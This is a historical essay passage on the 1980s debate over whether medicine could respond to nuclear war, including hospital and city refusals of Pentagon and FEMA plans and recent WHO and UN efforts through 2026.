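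Howard Hiatt, dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, gave an example of how much treatment a single patient can need. A 22-year-old man with third-degree burns over 85 percent of his body went to a special burn unit, where he received 281 units of plasma, 147 of red blood cells, 37 of platelets and 36 of serum albumin, a blood protein. Surgeons operated on him six times. He died on the thirty-third day. The College expected a single nuclear explosion to cause tens of thousands of burns this severe. Ten thousand patients like this one would need nearly 1.5 million units of red cells, more than a tenth of what Americans then donated in a year.

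Hiatt's patient shows that doctors could not maintain peacetime standards after an attack, but his treatment is a poor guide to what they would do instead. With little blood and few surgeons, they would treat the pain of a man burned that severely and save the plasma for people who might live.

If Detroit had been the only city hit, hospitals elsewhere could in principle have taken perhaps half of its injured, provided anyone could have moved them. American community hospitals had about a million beds around 1980, and about a quarter were empty on a typical day. Even then, *The medical implications of nuclear war*, edited by Solomon and Marston for the Institute of Medicine in 1986, estimates that Detroit's survivors would have needed about forty times as many burn beds as the whole country had.

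### A war on the whole country

In a large war, every city would need help at the same time. Herbert Abrams, a Harvard radiologist who helped found IPPNW, estimated that an attack on American cities and population centers would kill 86 million people immediately, according to The Harvard Crimson's *War Aftermath Described* (1981). He expected infection and the spread of communicable disease to be the survivors' most serious medical problems.

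About 230 million people lived in the United States in 1981, so by Abrams's estimate more than 60 percent of them would survive at first. FEMA's own figure for an attack without evacuation was 40 percent, though the two estimates assumed different attacks. Abrams's pessimism was about the weeks that followed, when tens of millions of people would be living in crowded shelters without clean water or antibiotics. The College added that radiation-resistant microbes might mutate and set off epidemics of plague, polio and typhoid. This was speculative and unnecessary to the argument, because dirty water spreads typhoid without any mutation.

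Abrams argued in *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World* (1986) that any assessment of the chances of survival has to compare survivors' medical needs with what the health system could still provide. An attack would increase the need for care while reducing the supply. It could reduce the supply partly through an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can burn out electronics. According to the World Health Organization's *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987), a single explosion 350 kilometers up could cover practically the whole United States with the pulse. Hospitals far from any bomb could lose their power, telephones and equipment.

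Two international groups of experts reached the same conclusion as the College. In October 1981 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific body, brought together 14 specialists under its president, Carlos Chagas. Coleman (1982) quotes their statement at length in *The Hospital Response*. The specialists wrote that doctors turn to prevention when treatment is ineffective or its costs are too high to bear, and that both conditions applied to nuclear war. They added that even an attack on military targets alone would overwhelm a country's medical facilities, because the targets were widely scattered and fallout would drift. They concluded that "prevention is our only recourse."

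The specialists also said that nobody could provide the care that "even a few" of the severely burned would need. This is wrong in general, since burn units treat a few such people every week, but care becomes impossible when there are tens of thousands of patients and few working hospitals.

In 1983, a WHO committee told governments that nobody could systematically prepare health services for a nuclear war. WHO's member states endorsed its findings, according to that year's United Nations yearbook. In the 1987 revision, WHO experts wrote that the world's health services could not help "in any significant way" and that the only approach was primary prevention, the medical term for stopping a disease before it starts.

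The 1987 report also put more weight on fire and climate. It said that the many fires in a bombed city could merge into a superfire that would kill three to four times as many people as the blast, including people in underground shelters. Smoke from burning cities could also block sunlight. If about a quarter of the combustible material in the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries burned, temperatures might fall by more than 10°C over much of the northern hemisphere. The report acknowledged that the size of the cooling was "a matter of much debate", but even a few degrees could damage harvests. Hospitals are almost useless against famine, so the physicians' conclusion about a large war was stronger than in 1982, though the reason had less to do with medicine. The risk of famine also weakened FEMA's case, because a family that followed all the advice in the booklet could still starve the next winter.

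### Caldicott's version for the public

Helen Caldicott, who had revived PSR, took the argument to people who did not read medical journals. Her book *Nuclear Madness* (1978) describes a full nuclear exchange that lasts 30 to 60 minutes and flattens every American city of 25,000 people or more. Survivors come out of their shelters to find food, air and water "poisonously radioactive". Leukemia is "rampant" within five years, and other cancers follow over the next few decades. Eventually "bands of roving humanoids", mutants hardly recognizable as people, inhabit the planet.

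In lectures, PSR's speakers often described a bomb falling on the audience's own city, starting with the damage at the crater and moving outward. In *The Last Epidemic* (1981), a film made from a PSR symposium in San Francisco, Jack Geiger describes what a nuclear explosion would do to that city. In 1982 Canada's National Film Board released *If You Love This Planet*, which shows Caldicott lecturing to students in Plattsburgh, where FEMA had printed evacuation routes in the telephone book. These talks gave listeners a much clearer picture of an attack than a ratio of patients to hospital beds could.

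Caldicott also went well beyond the evidence. Bruce Clayton, a plant ecologist who wrote survival manuals, checked her *Nuclear Madness* passage by passage in Reason's *Don't Plan to Die*. Caldicott had written that a 1,000-megaton bomb exploded in space could devastate six western states. Clayton pointed out that no such bomb existed and that the largest ever tested was under 60 megatons. Damage also doesn't grow in proportion to a bomb's power, since a bomb ten times as powerful reaches only about twice as far.

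His figures on radiation came from studies of Japanese survivors and from the National Academy of Sciences. Adults who received 100 to 200 rem (a unit of radiation dose) could expect two to four cases of leukemia per thousand. Among 5,700 heavily irradiated Japanese survivors, 47 died of cancer between 1960 and 1970, compared with an expected 30. The Academy had estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would raise the rate of birth defects from 60 per thousand births to a peak of 61. These harms are real, but they do not amount to rampant leukemia or widespread mutation.

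Clayton made serious mistakes of his own. He wrote that Hiroshima had no firestorm, but it did. He claimed that an informed and prepared family could have a nearly 100 percent chance of long-term survival, but no family near a target could count on that. He also reassured readers that "nights would be normal" after conceding that the Academy expected the ozone layer to thin by 30 to 70 percent, enough to give white people a severe sunburn within minutes.

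He also accepted that the arsenals could kill about half the population of each warring country. In doing so, he accepted most of the physicians' argument, because no health system could cope with the injuries that would accompany so many deaths. Caldicott's talk of mutants added nothing to the medical case and gave critics an easy way to dismiss it.

### Adequate care and useful care

The College's formal position was that no *adequate* preparedness was possible, but in its supporting argument it went further and called medical disaster planning for nuclear war "futile". Care would be inadequate if most of the injured got much less than a hospital would give them in peacetime, but it would still be useful if it prevented some deaths or let people die in less pain.

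Suppose that 50,000 of Detroit's 500,000 injured would live only if someone stopped their bleeding, cleaned their wounds and gave them fluids in the first few days, and that helpers reached one in five of them. The helpers would save 10,000 people, only 2 percent of the injured. These numbers are invented, but they show how a hopelessly inadequate response could still save thousands of lives.

Pain relief is another example. Miller recounts that Lown, Sidel and Geiger, in their 1962 article on the physician's role, warned that doctors would face daily requests for euthanasia on a scale they had never known. They thought the Hippocratic Oath and the profession's codes of ethics gave no easy answer. Clayton, responding to people who hoped the first bomb would fall on them, wrote that antiaircraft gunners almost directly under the Hiroshima explosion lived for more than a day in agony. A doctor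 with only morphine could do a great deal for people in that condition, so it would be strange to call such care futile.

The College reasoned differently about nuclear accidents than about nuclear war. After Three Mile Island, worried patients flooded local doctors with calls the doctors did not know how to answer. Gordon MacLeod, then Pennsylvania's health secretary, said the emergency medical network had faced a possible "whole systems failure". The College urged more preparation. It wanted medical staff trained to treat blast, radiation and burn injuries and to triage patients by who most needed care and could benefit from it. It also advised health departments to hold regular rehearsals.

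A reactor accident causes few blast injuries. The training that the College recommended for accidents would be at least as useful on the edge of a bombed city. The College treated the two cases differently because of their scale, which does justify different expectations, since a hospital may be able to rehearse for fifty burn patients but not for fifty thousand. Even so, staff who had rehearsed for fifty would save more people after a bombing than staff who had not rehearsed at all.

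### The doctors who wanted to prepare

Some physicians objected to the no-medical-response message for this reason and formed Doctors for Disaster Preparedness, whose supporters accused PSR of refusing to cooperate with disaster planning on the ground that such planning "invites nuclear war". In 1983 the California Medical Association, which had until then held that prevention was the only defense, resolved to work with state authorities on plans for the medical consequences of a nuclear war. Arizona's medical association passed a similar resolution in 1987. The California text, Dick (1983), *California Medical Association on Nuclear War Preparedness*, is available on a website that favors civil defense.

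Arthur Dick, the California physician who wrote the resolution, argued that nuclear war could well happen within a generation, whatever the major powers intended. He argued that one explosion would not automatically set off all the others, and that even an all-out war would probably leave "many pockets of survivors who are relatively unscathed". Dick found it appalling that organized medicine had no plans to help them, and blamed its "preoccupation with prevention".

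Dick's central point is sound. The College's figures describe a bombed city, and the College had little to offer a doctor in a town a hundred miles away that had a working hospital, expected fallout and was receiving evacuees. Doctors there could have done useful work with antibiotics, clean water and some knowledge of radiation sickness.

Other parts of the resolution are weaker. Dick argued that almost 2,000 nuclear explosions had already taken place without seriously hurting life on earth. Nearly all were tests in deserts, on remote islands or underground, spread over four decades. They are very weak evidence about the effects of hundreds of explosions over cities in one week. IPPNW (2026) also attributes about a million excess cancer deaths to the tests.

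Survivalists as well as doctors criticized FEMA's evacuation plan, known as crisis relocation. These doctors thought survival was the wrong subject, while survivalists wanted to prepare but distrusted the government's approach. In a note printed with Clayton's article in Reason, Robert Poole called the plan a "nonstarter" because host towns would not want the evacuees, and he worried that its defeat would discredit civil defense altogether. He told readers not to depend on the government and to learn to build cheap shelters and radiation detectors themselves.

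### A single small bomb

The case for preparing is strongest for a single explosion, such as a terrorist attack or an accidental launch. FEMA's current planning guidance for a nuclear detonation, last revised in 2022, grew out of work on a 10-kiloton bomb exploded at ground level, somewhat less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb and a hundredth as powerful as the one in the Detroit example. The area of blast damage grows roughly with the two-thirds power of a bomb's yield, so this bomb would wreck about 3 square miles instead of 70.

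Planners expect few survivors within about half a mile of the detonation. They want rescuers to concentrate on the next half mile or so, where many people would be seriously injured but could survive with treatment. Farther out, most injuries would be minor and treatment could wait. Dangerous fallout might reach 10 to 20 miles downwind, and people there would need to spend the first day indoors, as FEMA's Ready campaign advises.

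The rule of thumb for how fast fallout decays shows why that first day matters so much. It amounts to a dose rate of about R × t^(−1.2) after t hours, where R is the rate after one hour. Someone who stays in the same place from hour 1 to hour T therefore receives a total dose of about

5R × (1 − T^(−0.2)).

If radiation in a suburb measures 200 rem per hour at the end of the first hour, a person who stays in the open until the end of the first day receives about 470 rem. That dose would kill many people even with treatment, and probably most people without it. A person in a basement that blocks nine-tenths of the radiation receives 47 rem, too little to make most people ill. The total dose in the open would be about 690 rem over two weeks, with about two-thirds of it received in the first day.

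The physicians took the number of injured as given and showed that hospitals could not cope with it. That is reasonable for burns and crushed limbs, which happen within seconds. But radiation sickness from fallout results from hours of exposure, and sheltering in a basement can prevent it. Staying indoors can therefore greatly reduce the number of people who need a doctor.

Doctors can also do more after a single explosion, because hospitals in the rest of the country would still be working. A network of American cancer and transplant centers trains to receive radiation patients from such an attack. There would still be far too little burn care, and many people would die waiting for it.

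The height at which a bomb explodes also affects how much rescuers can do. WHO experts noted that a one-megaton bomb causes local fallout only if it bursts below about 860 meters, while its blast does the most damage from about 3,200 meters. A burst high enough to damage the widest area therefore leaves much less fallout to keep rescuers out. At ground level, the same bomb flattens a smaller area but contaminates a much larger one. In a large war, a city could suffer both the most widespread blast injuries and the worst fallout, but from separate explosions.

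### Does preparing get in the way of preventing?

In ordinary medicine, prevention and treatment go together. Doctors tell smokers to quit and still operate on lung cancer. They vaccinate people against rabies, which is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, and still sedate the patients they cannot save. When treatment fails, doctors have good reason to put more effort into prevention, but not to stop treating patients.

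To show that preparing for nuclear war was incompatible with preventing it, the physicians also had to argue that preparation would make war more likely, and some did. They worried that hospital plans would give the public a false sense of safety and make nuclear war look like something a government could manage. Some hospitals turned down a Pentagon plan for reserve beds for the same reason.

The trade-off is the same as for evacuation. If medical planning saves a share f of the people who would otherwise die in a war, it does net harm once it raises the chance of war by more than a fraction f / (1 − f). If planning would save half of those people, the chance of war would have to double to cancel the benefit. If it would save only 1 percent, a rise of about 1 percent (from 10 percent to 10.1, for example) would be enough. The less medicine could achieve after a large war, the less added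 risk of war anyone should accept in order to plan for it, and this was the physicians' best argument.

The objection applies much more to crisis relocation and public promises of survival than to ordinary medical readiness. Soviet leaders might have misread an evacuation, but a course on treating burns or a stock of antibiotics in a county hospital seems unlikely to change anyone's decision in Moscow or Washington. Nor would either tempt a terrorist or cause an accidental launch.

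"Prevention" also doesn't specify what governments should do. The College urged the US government to continue talks on mutual disarmament, while the WHO experts declined to recommend any political steps. Supporters of nuclear deterrence would say that they too were preventing war. Medical training helps doctors estimate how many people a bomb would burn, but it helps much less in judging whether a new missile or a freeze makes a nuclear attack less likely.

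### The claim in 2025 and 2026

WHO published its third and most recent report on nuclear weapons and health in 1993. Its mandate to work on the subject lapsed in 2020, which IPPNW's *We need to end nuclear weapons before they end us* (2025) describes as a routine conclusion of its term. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, voted to restore the mandate. The draft text, the World Health Assembly's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), asks WHO's director-general to update the old reports and to report on progress in 2029.

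The vote was 84 to 14, with 28 abstentions, according to Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*. Russia and North Korea led the opposition, and Britain, France and ten other European states also voted no. The British delegate, speaking for about 16 countries, said everyone already understood how devastating a nuclear war would be and that the update would duplicate work at the United Nations. India doubted that another study would add anything and abstained. The objection has some force for the general picture but less for the details, because the climate estimates and the likely size of an attack have both changed since 1993.

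The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* records the appointment of a panel of 21 scientists in July 2025. The panel is to study how a nuclear war would affect climate, farming, public health and the economy, over periods from days to decades, and the General Assembly will consider its report in 2027. The last UN study of this kind dates from 1988. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a public consultation in April 2026 at which experts pointed to research suggesting that even a limited nuclear exchange could cut harvests far from the fighting.

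Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair of the panel, is a physician who survived the Nagasaki bombing and heads IPPNW's branch there. He told reporters that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. The panel still has to determine whether that is true, and the claim goes further than the estimates that IPPNW's allies use. The panel's mandate also does not specifically cover what sheltering or medical care could achieve, so its report may not help settle the 1980s dispute.

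Medical journals have taken up prevention more widely than they did in the 1980s. In *Reducing the risks of nuclear war*, a joint editorial by leading journal editors and IPPNW figures, Abbasi, Ali and colleagues (2023) wrote that a war with 250 weapons could kill 120 million people outright and put 2 billion at risk of famine. They estimated that a large war between the United States and Russia could kill 200 million or more people in the near term and possibly 5 to 6 billion through a nuclear winter. Most of the deaths in that second estimate come from hunger, whereas the College wrote mainly about burns, hospital beds and blood supplies in 1982. The editorial asked nuclear states to promise not to use the weapons first and to take them off high alert. A joint statement in 134 journals followed in May 2025, according to IPPNW's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025). In November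 2026, more than 100 journals, including *The Lancet* and *The BMJ*, called for "primary prevention" through the abolition of nuclear weapons, according to IPPNW's *Over 100 medical journals call for nuclear weapons elimination* (2026).

WHO's member states have meanwhile kept working on preparation. In May 2026 they adopted *Radiation and health* (World Health Assembly, 2026), a resolution on strengthening protection, preparedness and response worldwide. The resolution lists the decision on the effects of nuclear war among the earlier decisions it builds on. Governments evidently see no contradiction in asking one health agency both to document why nuclear war must not happen and to prepare for radiation emergencies.

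IPPNW, by contrast, has broadened the old claim. On December 3, 2026, according to IPPNW, its co-president Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, told a UN conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons that no health system on earth could "meaningfully respond to even a single nuclear detonation". Juva cited Hiroshima, where the bomb destroyed 42 of 45 hospitals, and Nagasaki, where the bomb killed about 900 staff, students and patients at the university hospital. Juva is right about a large bomb on a large city if "meaningfully" means adequately. But the claim is wrong if it means that nothing doctors or officials did would save many lives after the single small bomb that American planners prepare for, because people who stay in a basement for a day may never need a hospital.

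## Hospitals and local governments that refused to take part

The physicians' message left most listeners with little to do. Few doctors had any say over missiles or treaties, and supporting "prevention" might mean no more than signing a petition. But in 1981 two federal programs needed local consent. The Defense Department was asking civilian hospitals to promise beds for soldiers wounded in a future war, and FEMA needed cities and counties to work out the details of their own evacuation. A medical staff or city council that thought the government was making false promises about nuclear war could act on that view by refusing to take part.

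### Fifty beds for wounded soldiers

In early 1980 the Carter administration began asking civilian hospitals to lend beds for wartime casualties, under a Defense Department plan called the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System. Military hospitals in the United States had about 300,000 beds at the end of the Second World War and 18,000 by the early 1980s. *A Study to Develop a Conceptual Outline of an Integrated CONUS Medical Mobilization Plan* (Lorenzen, 1988) reports that a 1978 Pentagon exercise showed the services could not care for the wounded of a large war. In May 1982 a Senate subcommittee heard that if NATO and the Warsaw Pact went to war, the department could give emergency surgery to only one in ten of the casualties who needed it. Civilian hospitals had spare beds, and borrowing them would cost far less than keeping military ones empty.

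Coleman, a Catholic moral theologian, quotes the memorandum of understanding that a hospital signed when it joined. If the President declared a national emergency, the hospital would provide 50 to 80 beds and all necessary treatment, and the department would pay its regular charges. Until then the hospital would use the beds as usual. It also agreed to plan with the military for admitting and discharging patients, and to hold an exercise every year.

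*Making the Unthinkable Appear Routine* (Flower and Jacobs, 1982), by two Bay Area activists who opposed the plan, lists further conditions from the Pentagon's handbook. Hospitals would report their free beds daily to a military liaison officer and fill in a questionnaire on the age, sex and draft status of their staff. They might get a day or two's notice to clear beds, or none, and the plan made no provision for the patients already in them. Flower and Jacobs acknowledge that the agreement was not binding.

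Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) also objected to the Pentagon's design for the system, though they accepted that the country needed one. GAO's *Implementation of a Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System Should Be Suspended* (1979) found basic problems in the study behind the Pentagon's plan. Eight months later, GAO's *The Congress Should Mandate Formation of a Military-VA-Civilian Contingency Hospital System* (1980) called for a system set up by law, with a larger role for the Veterans Administration (VA).

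### Was it a plan for nuclear war?

Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) thought the Pentagon's hospital plan was meant for nuclear war. The plan's handbook predicted that a large war overseas would "produce casualties at a higher rate than any other war in history", and opponents argued that only nuclear weapons could do that. John Moxley, the Pentagon's chief health official, added to the suspicion in May 1981. He wrote that a conventional war was the most likely kind, but that planners had to consider that it could escalate to a "tactical nuclear exchange", meaning the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield. By January 1982 the department was more careful. Major Michael Vojtasko, the plan's deputy director, wrote that the system did not assume nuclear casualties and that "advanced weaponry" in its literature did not include nuclear weapons.

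*This Date in UCSF History* (Synapse, 1982) summarizes statements from both sides that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed on March 25, 1982. John Beary, a Pentagon health official, denied that the plan was for a limited nuclear war. He wrote that conventional wars also cause blast and burn injuries, though it would be "absurd to deny the possibility" that someone might use nuclear weapons as long as they exist. He added that the beds could also be used after a massive earthquake. PSR's executive committee replied by quoting administration advisers who described using nuclear weapons first if the United States was losing a conventional war, then moving on to larger ones. The committee also argued that the plan would need an act of Congress and a draft of doctors.

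PSR also argued from the number of beds. It counted 112,000 that the military could already draw on from its own hospitals, the VA and wartime mobilization. Another 50,000 would bring the total above the 153,000 American casualties of the whole Vietnam War. The comparison suggests that planners expected a war much worse than Vietnam, but not necessarily a nuclear one, since the United States had built up nearly twice as many beds for the Second World War. PSR's count of 112,000 also looks high. The VA reported in 1986 that it could free 32,500 beds within a month, so mobilization would have had to supply about 60,000 more to reach that figure.

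Flower and Jacobs found 11 severe burn cases in the handbook's list of 100 likely injuries and illnesses, which they thought might represent radiation victims. But they pointed out that a nuclear war would produce a far higher share of such patients, which suggests the planners had a conventional war in mind.

The physicians' medical argument did not fit this plan well. They had shown that a bombed city would have too few hospitals for its injured, but the Pentagon was planning to fly wounded soldiers home to a country that had not been attacked, where doctors could treat them properly. PSR therefore had to rely on the claim that the plan made nuclear war more likely by making a war in Europe look manageable.

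The radiologist Herbert Abrams had estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 86 million Americans. At that toll, a plan whose extra beds saved 5,000 soldiers in a conventional war would do net harm if it raised the chance of escalation to all-out nuclear war by more than about 1 in 17,000. PSR needed only a tiny effect to be right, but nobody could measure an effect that small or tell whether the plan raised or lowered the risk. If American leaders would turn to nuclear weapons when they were losing, as PSR's own quotations suggested, better support for the conventional army might make them less likely to do so.

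The American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association both supported the plan. The hospital association's president, J. Alexander McMahon, said he could not understand how anyone believed that refusing to join would deter nuclear war. *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*, a commentary from the Association of the United States Army, accused PSR of putting political goals ahead of the lives of fellow citizens in uniform. Its headline included the claim that soldiers' lives "are held hostage".

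### Who refused and who joined

Most of the best-documented refusals came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Pentagon had first presented the plan. Opponents there included PSR, health workers' unions, Latino community groups and the Catholic archbishop, John Quinn, who in October 1981 urged Catholic hospitals to oppose the system if it rested on an "illusion" of effective medical care. The hospitals gave various reasons:

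- Contra Costa County Hospital refused in September 1981, the first in the country to do so formally, according to Flower and Jacobs. The president of its medical staff wrote that joining would give "tacit approval for the planning of a nuclear war", and also mentioned cuts in social services.
- Queen of the Valley Hospital in Napa withdrew in October. Its administrator wanted to protest against the arms race and a climate in which people were coming to accept nuclear war as "rational".
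- The Sisters of Mercy of Burlingame told their hospitals in December not to sign, because they believed a conventional war would inevitably turn nuclear.
- Mary's Help Hospital in Daly City withdrew because it did not want to deceive the public about what doctors could do after a nuclear attack.
- The University of California kept its five main hospitals out in December. Officials cited state privacy law and existing emergency programs, though Flower and Jacobs credit public protest.

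Only Mary's Help directly repeated the "no medical response" message. An administrator at San Francisco General Hospital was about to sign an agreement to take part until nearly 100 people rallied outside. Many opponents there feared that the public hospital, which treated the poor, would lose scarce beds. Flower and Jacobs criticized Physicians for Social Responsibility for objecting only to nuclear war, not to war in general.

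Motives were mixed in Massachusetts too. A member of Cambridge City Hospital's planning board told the Harvard student newspaper that joining "could be interpreted as pro-nuclear". Another member said the hospital was small and did not want to seem unpatriotic by making a more pointed decision, according to Baughman's *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan*. Two other Harvard-affiliated hospitals, Beth Israel and New England Deaconess, did not formally join but unofficially committed 105 and 25 beds respectively. Brigham and Women's joined, committing 50 beds.

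Stanford's hospital board likewise declined to promise a fixed number of beds but said it would provide whatever it could, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Pentagon Health Plan*. The charge about hostages was unfair to these hospitals, which refused to sign in advance but were not turning away the wounded. It was fairer to PSR, which was trying to keep the Pentagon from getting the beds.

PSR did not succeed in that. The number of beds pledged to the Pentagon almost doubled while the refusals were making news, from 19,000 in October 1981 to 30,932 from 366 hospitals early in 1982 and nearly 36,000 from 433 hospitals by that March. In April 1983 the Surgeon General announced that the 50,000-bed system was in place and called the response of civilian hospitals "excellent" (Koop (1983), in *Partnership for Preparedness*). Hospitals had pledged 63,323 beds by the time the department closed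 the system on January 1, 1986. No comparable national count of refusals seems to exist.

The successor, the National Disaster Medical System, covered earthquakes and other peacetime disasters as well as casualties from a war overseas, so a hospital could now join without appearing to endorse a war. By July 1988, according to Lorenzen, about 1,600 hospitals had pledged more than 112,000 beds.

### Cambridge and the cities that followed

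Cambridge, Massachusetts, became the first local government to reject crisis relocation. The state planned to send the city's 100,000 residents to Greenfield, a town of 20,000 about 100 miles west. Planners expected the move to take about 60 hours. Garcia reports in *The Civil Defense Solution* that they took comfort from a survey in which 95 percent of Greenfield's families said they would share their homes. People without cars would take a train that needed two and a half hours each way. One train could make twelve round trips in 60 hours, so if 20,000 residents had no car, it would have to carry nearly 1,700 people per trip.

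At a three-hour city council hearing in March 1981, local scientists ridiculed the plan. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had helped build the first atomic bombs, said disarmament was the only route to safety. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Councilors Debate Nuclear Threat*, a state civil defense official named Forbes replied that the peace movement "has failed, year after year" and that a good evacuation plan would make an attack less likely.

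A week later the council told its civil defense director to stop planning the evacuation and to campaign instead for disarmament and the SALT II treaty. McKibben's *Cambridge To Advocate Disarmament* reports that David Wylie, one of the two councilors behind the decision, hoped to put the federal government "in an interesting position", where it would have to show that Cambridge was wrong or see other cities do the same.

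That summer the council mailed a ten-page booklet, *Cambridge and Nuclear Weapons*, to 30,000 homes at a cost of less than $6,000. It described the effects of a nuclear attack, told residents to draw their own conclusions, and urged them to act. According to The Harvard Crimson's *City Reprints Civil Defense Brochure*, council members expected people who understood their chances of survival to become more likely to favor disarmament. The mailing therefore relied on the redirection claim.

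The city printed another 10,000 copies of the booklet, and officials in Baltimore, Sacramento and Madison asked about using it as a model. By late October at least four other towns were considering something similar, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City's Disarmament Pamphlet Lauded* (1981). In September 1982 the city manager sent the council a legal opinion on setting up a commission for nuclear disarmament and peace education (Healy, 1982).

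But people who write away for a disarmament booklet probably favor disarmament already, and nobody surveyed the residents before and after the mailing. In November 1983, Cambridge voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons work in the city by 60 percent to 40, according to Physics Today's *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity*. The ban might have put some of them out of work, whereas they had lost nothing by rejecting an evacuation plan.

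Other governments refused on more practical grounds. Under Virginia's plan, 94,000 people would leave Alexandria, and 19,000 of them would drive six hours to Webster Springs, West Virginia, which had fewer than 1,000 residents and two grocery stores. The town's mayor hadn't heard about the plan. Alexandria's council rejected it unanimously in the spring of 1982. Southern Exposure's *Duck and Cover* also lists New York City, Houston, San Francisco, Sacramento, Marin County in California, and Greensboro, North Carolina, among the places that refused.

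In Greensboro, the opposition came from the emergency manager, Marilyn Braun. She had spent several years studying FEMA's material and found that her office was paying $1,200 a year to store outdated medical supplies and inedible food. The plan was to move 360,000 people into six surrounding counties, one of which had three doctors and was about to lose one. Braun had no moral objection to civil defense. She said saving lives from a nuclear attack "would be a great gift to the community", but she did not know how to do it and would not tell people otherwise. She began removing buildings from the official list of shelters and set up a committee of almost 30 residents to check her findings.

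Braun had been giving much the same talk on nuclear war for four years. At first people laughed or did not want to hear it. Then "suddenly this year", she said in 1982, they began asking for it instead of the talks on tornadoes and power cuts. Her experience is useful evidence on the redirection claim because something other than her message must have made people want to hear it, such as the news from Washington or the growing freeze campaign.

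### How crisis relocation faded

A FEMA official told Garcia that planning would "simply not take place in Cambridge" and that only 11 of 3,000 cities had opposed it. FEMA later told GAO that 39 local governments had opposed it by June 1982. That is little more than 1 percent of the 3,000, but some were very large. About 10 million people lived in Cambridge, Alexandria and the places that Southern Exposure lists, or 7 percent of the 145 million Americans FEMA wanted to be able to move.

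FEMA depended on these governments. The Texas Observer (1980) had called the cooperation of cities and host areas the most important factor in whether relocation would succeed. According to later GAO testimony, FEMA had few field staff and spent about four-fifths of its civil defense money through grants and contracts, mostly with states and localities.

Far more places failed to take part because of cost or indifference than because of protest. FEMA paid up to half the salaries and running costs of local civil defense offices, and many local governments could not or would not pay the rest. GAO's *The Emergency Management Assistance Program Should Contribute More Directly To National Civil Defense Objectives* (1982) found that 47 million people lived in critical areas that received none of this money. Places that did receive it could largely set their own goals. Even where officials helped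 planners collect information, they had done little to work out how an evacuation would run.

The program's most serious setback came from Congress. For fiscal year 1983, the administration wanted to raise civil defense spending by about 70 percent after inflation, but Congress allowed about 6 percent. According to Blanchard, the House Appropriations Committee said that it favored more civil defense but "does not believe that the 'crisis relocation' plan will work".

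FEMA responded with the Integrated Emergency Management System, which it introduced in its budget request for 1984. Planners would prepare for any emergency their area might face, from tornadoes and chemical spills to nuclear attack, and concentrate on what all emergencies require, such as warning, communications, shelter and evacuation. Congress had already made this easier in 1981 by allowing local officials to spend civil defense money on peacetime disasters, as long as the spending also helped them prepare for an attack.

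The change did not satisfy Congress at first. House appropriators thought that FEMA had kept the relocation plan under a new name. The Senate Armed Services Committee worried instead that money meant for nuclear defense would go to other things. Congress approved $169 million of the $253 million FEMA wanted. But Blanchard found that by July 1983 local governments were widely accepting the new plans. Relocation faded as a separate program. FEMA's state planners turned to evacuation plans for any hazard that gave enough warning. Its 1985 booklet still told households how to get ready to leave before a nuclear attack.

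Local refusals were probably a secondary cause of this change. Congress had kept civil defense short of money for most of the thirty years before any city refused to take part, and OTA had raised doubts in 1979 about evacuating the crowded coasts. Even if every council had cooperated, FEMA would still have lacked the money to stock shelters and the roads and housing needed to evacuate New York. But the refusals made these weaknesses easy to see. Braun testified before a House subcommittee in April 1982, and members of Congress who doubted the plan could now point to cities that had examined and rejected it. All-hazards planning also gave local officials something they already wanted, because most of them would face a flood or a chemical spill long before a nuclear attack.

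### Britain

British councils had a more direct effect. In 1980 the government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on how to build a refuge at home from doors, mattresses and bags of earth. Officials had planned to withhold it until a crisis, and its publication gave the peace movement an easy target. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*. Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free city that November, and many other councils, mostly Labour-run, followed.

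In 1982 Britain's Conservative government planned a national civil defense exercise called Hard Rock for the autumn. About 20 of the 54 county councils in England and Wales refused to take part, and in July the government called it off. A much larger share of councils refused than in the United States, and their refusals could do more damage because the counties were supposed to run the exercise, all at the same time. But the government could also compel councils to take part, and did so through regulations in 1983 that required them to make civil defense plans and join exercises, whereas FEMA could only offer American cities money.

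Some British medical bodies were wary of the nuclear debate. According to *The Second Congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the Royal College of General Practitioners advised its president not to attend the physicians' 1982 congress in Cambridge, England, in case it turned political. Sir Douglas Black, president of the Royal College of Physicians, did attend and told delegates that doctors had a duty to say that survivors of a nuclear war could not be fed or cared for, but had no special authority to tell politicians how to prevent one.

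The British Medical Association (BMA), which represents the country's doctors, studied the question for 18 months and published its report in early 1983. It concluded that a single Hiroshima-sized bomb on any British city would "completely overwhelm" the medical services, according to Wellcome Collection. The BMA expected 2 to 3 million deaths from burns, which the Home Office, the ministry responsible for civil defense, had left out of its estimates. The Home Office wrote to scientific advisers around England and Wales that the report was "strongly influenced" by the propaganda of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. In its own confidential guidance to the police, however, the Home Office admitted that casualties might overwhelm the surviving hospitals in some areas.

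## How denying protection might lead people to political action or to giving up

The Cambridge councilors who mailed out a booklet on nuclear attack expected residents who learned how poor their chances were to turn toward disarmament. But Bruce Clayton, who wrote survival manuals, argued in *Reason* that people who hear exaggerated accounts of nuclear war decide that survival is impossible, make no preparations, and may die when they could have lived. Both could be right, since a person can sign a petition without stocking a shelter, but a person can also do neither. Psychologists who study fear appeals have spent decades trying to work out when a frightening message gets people to act and when it only makes them avoid thinking about the subject.

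### When people act on a warning

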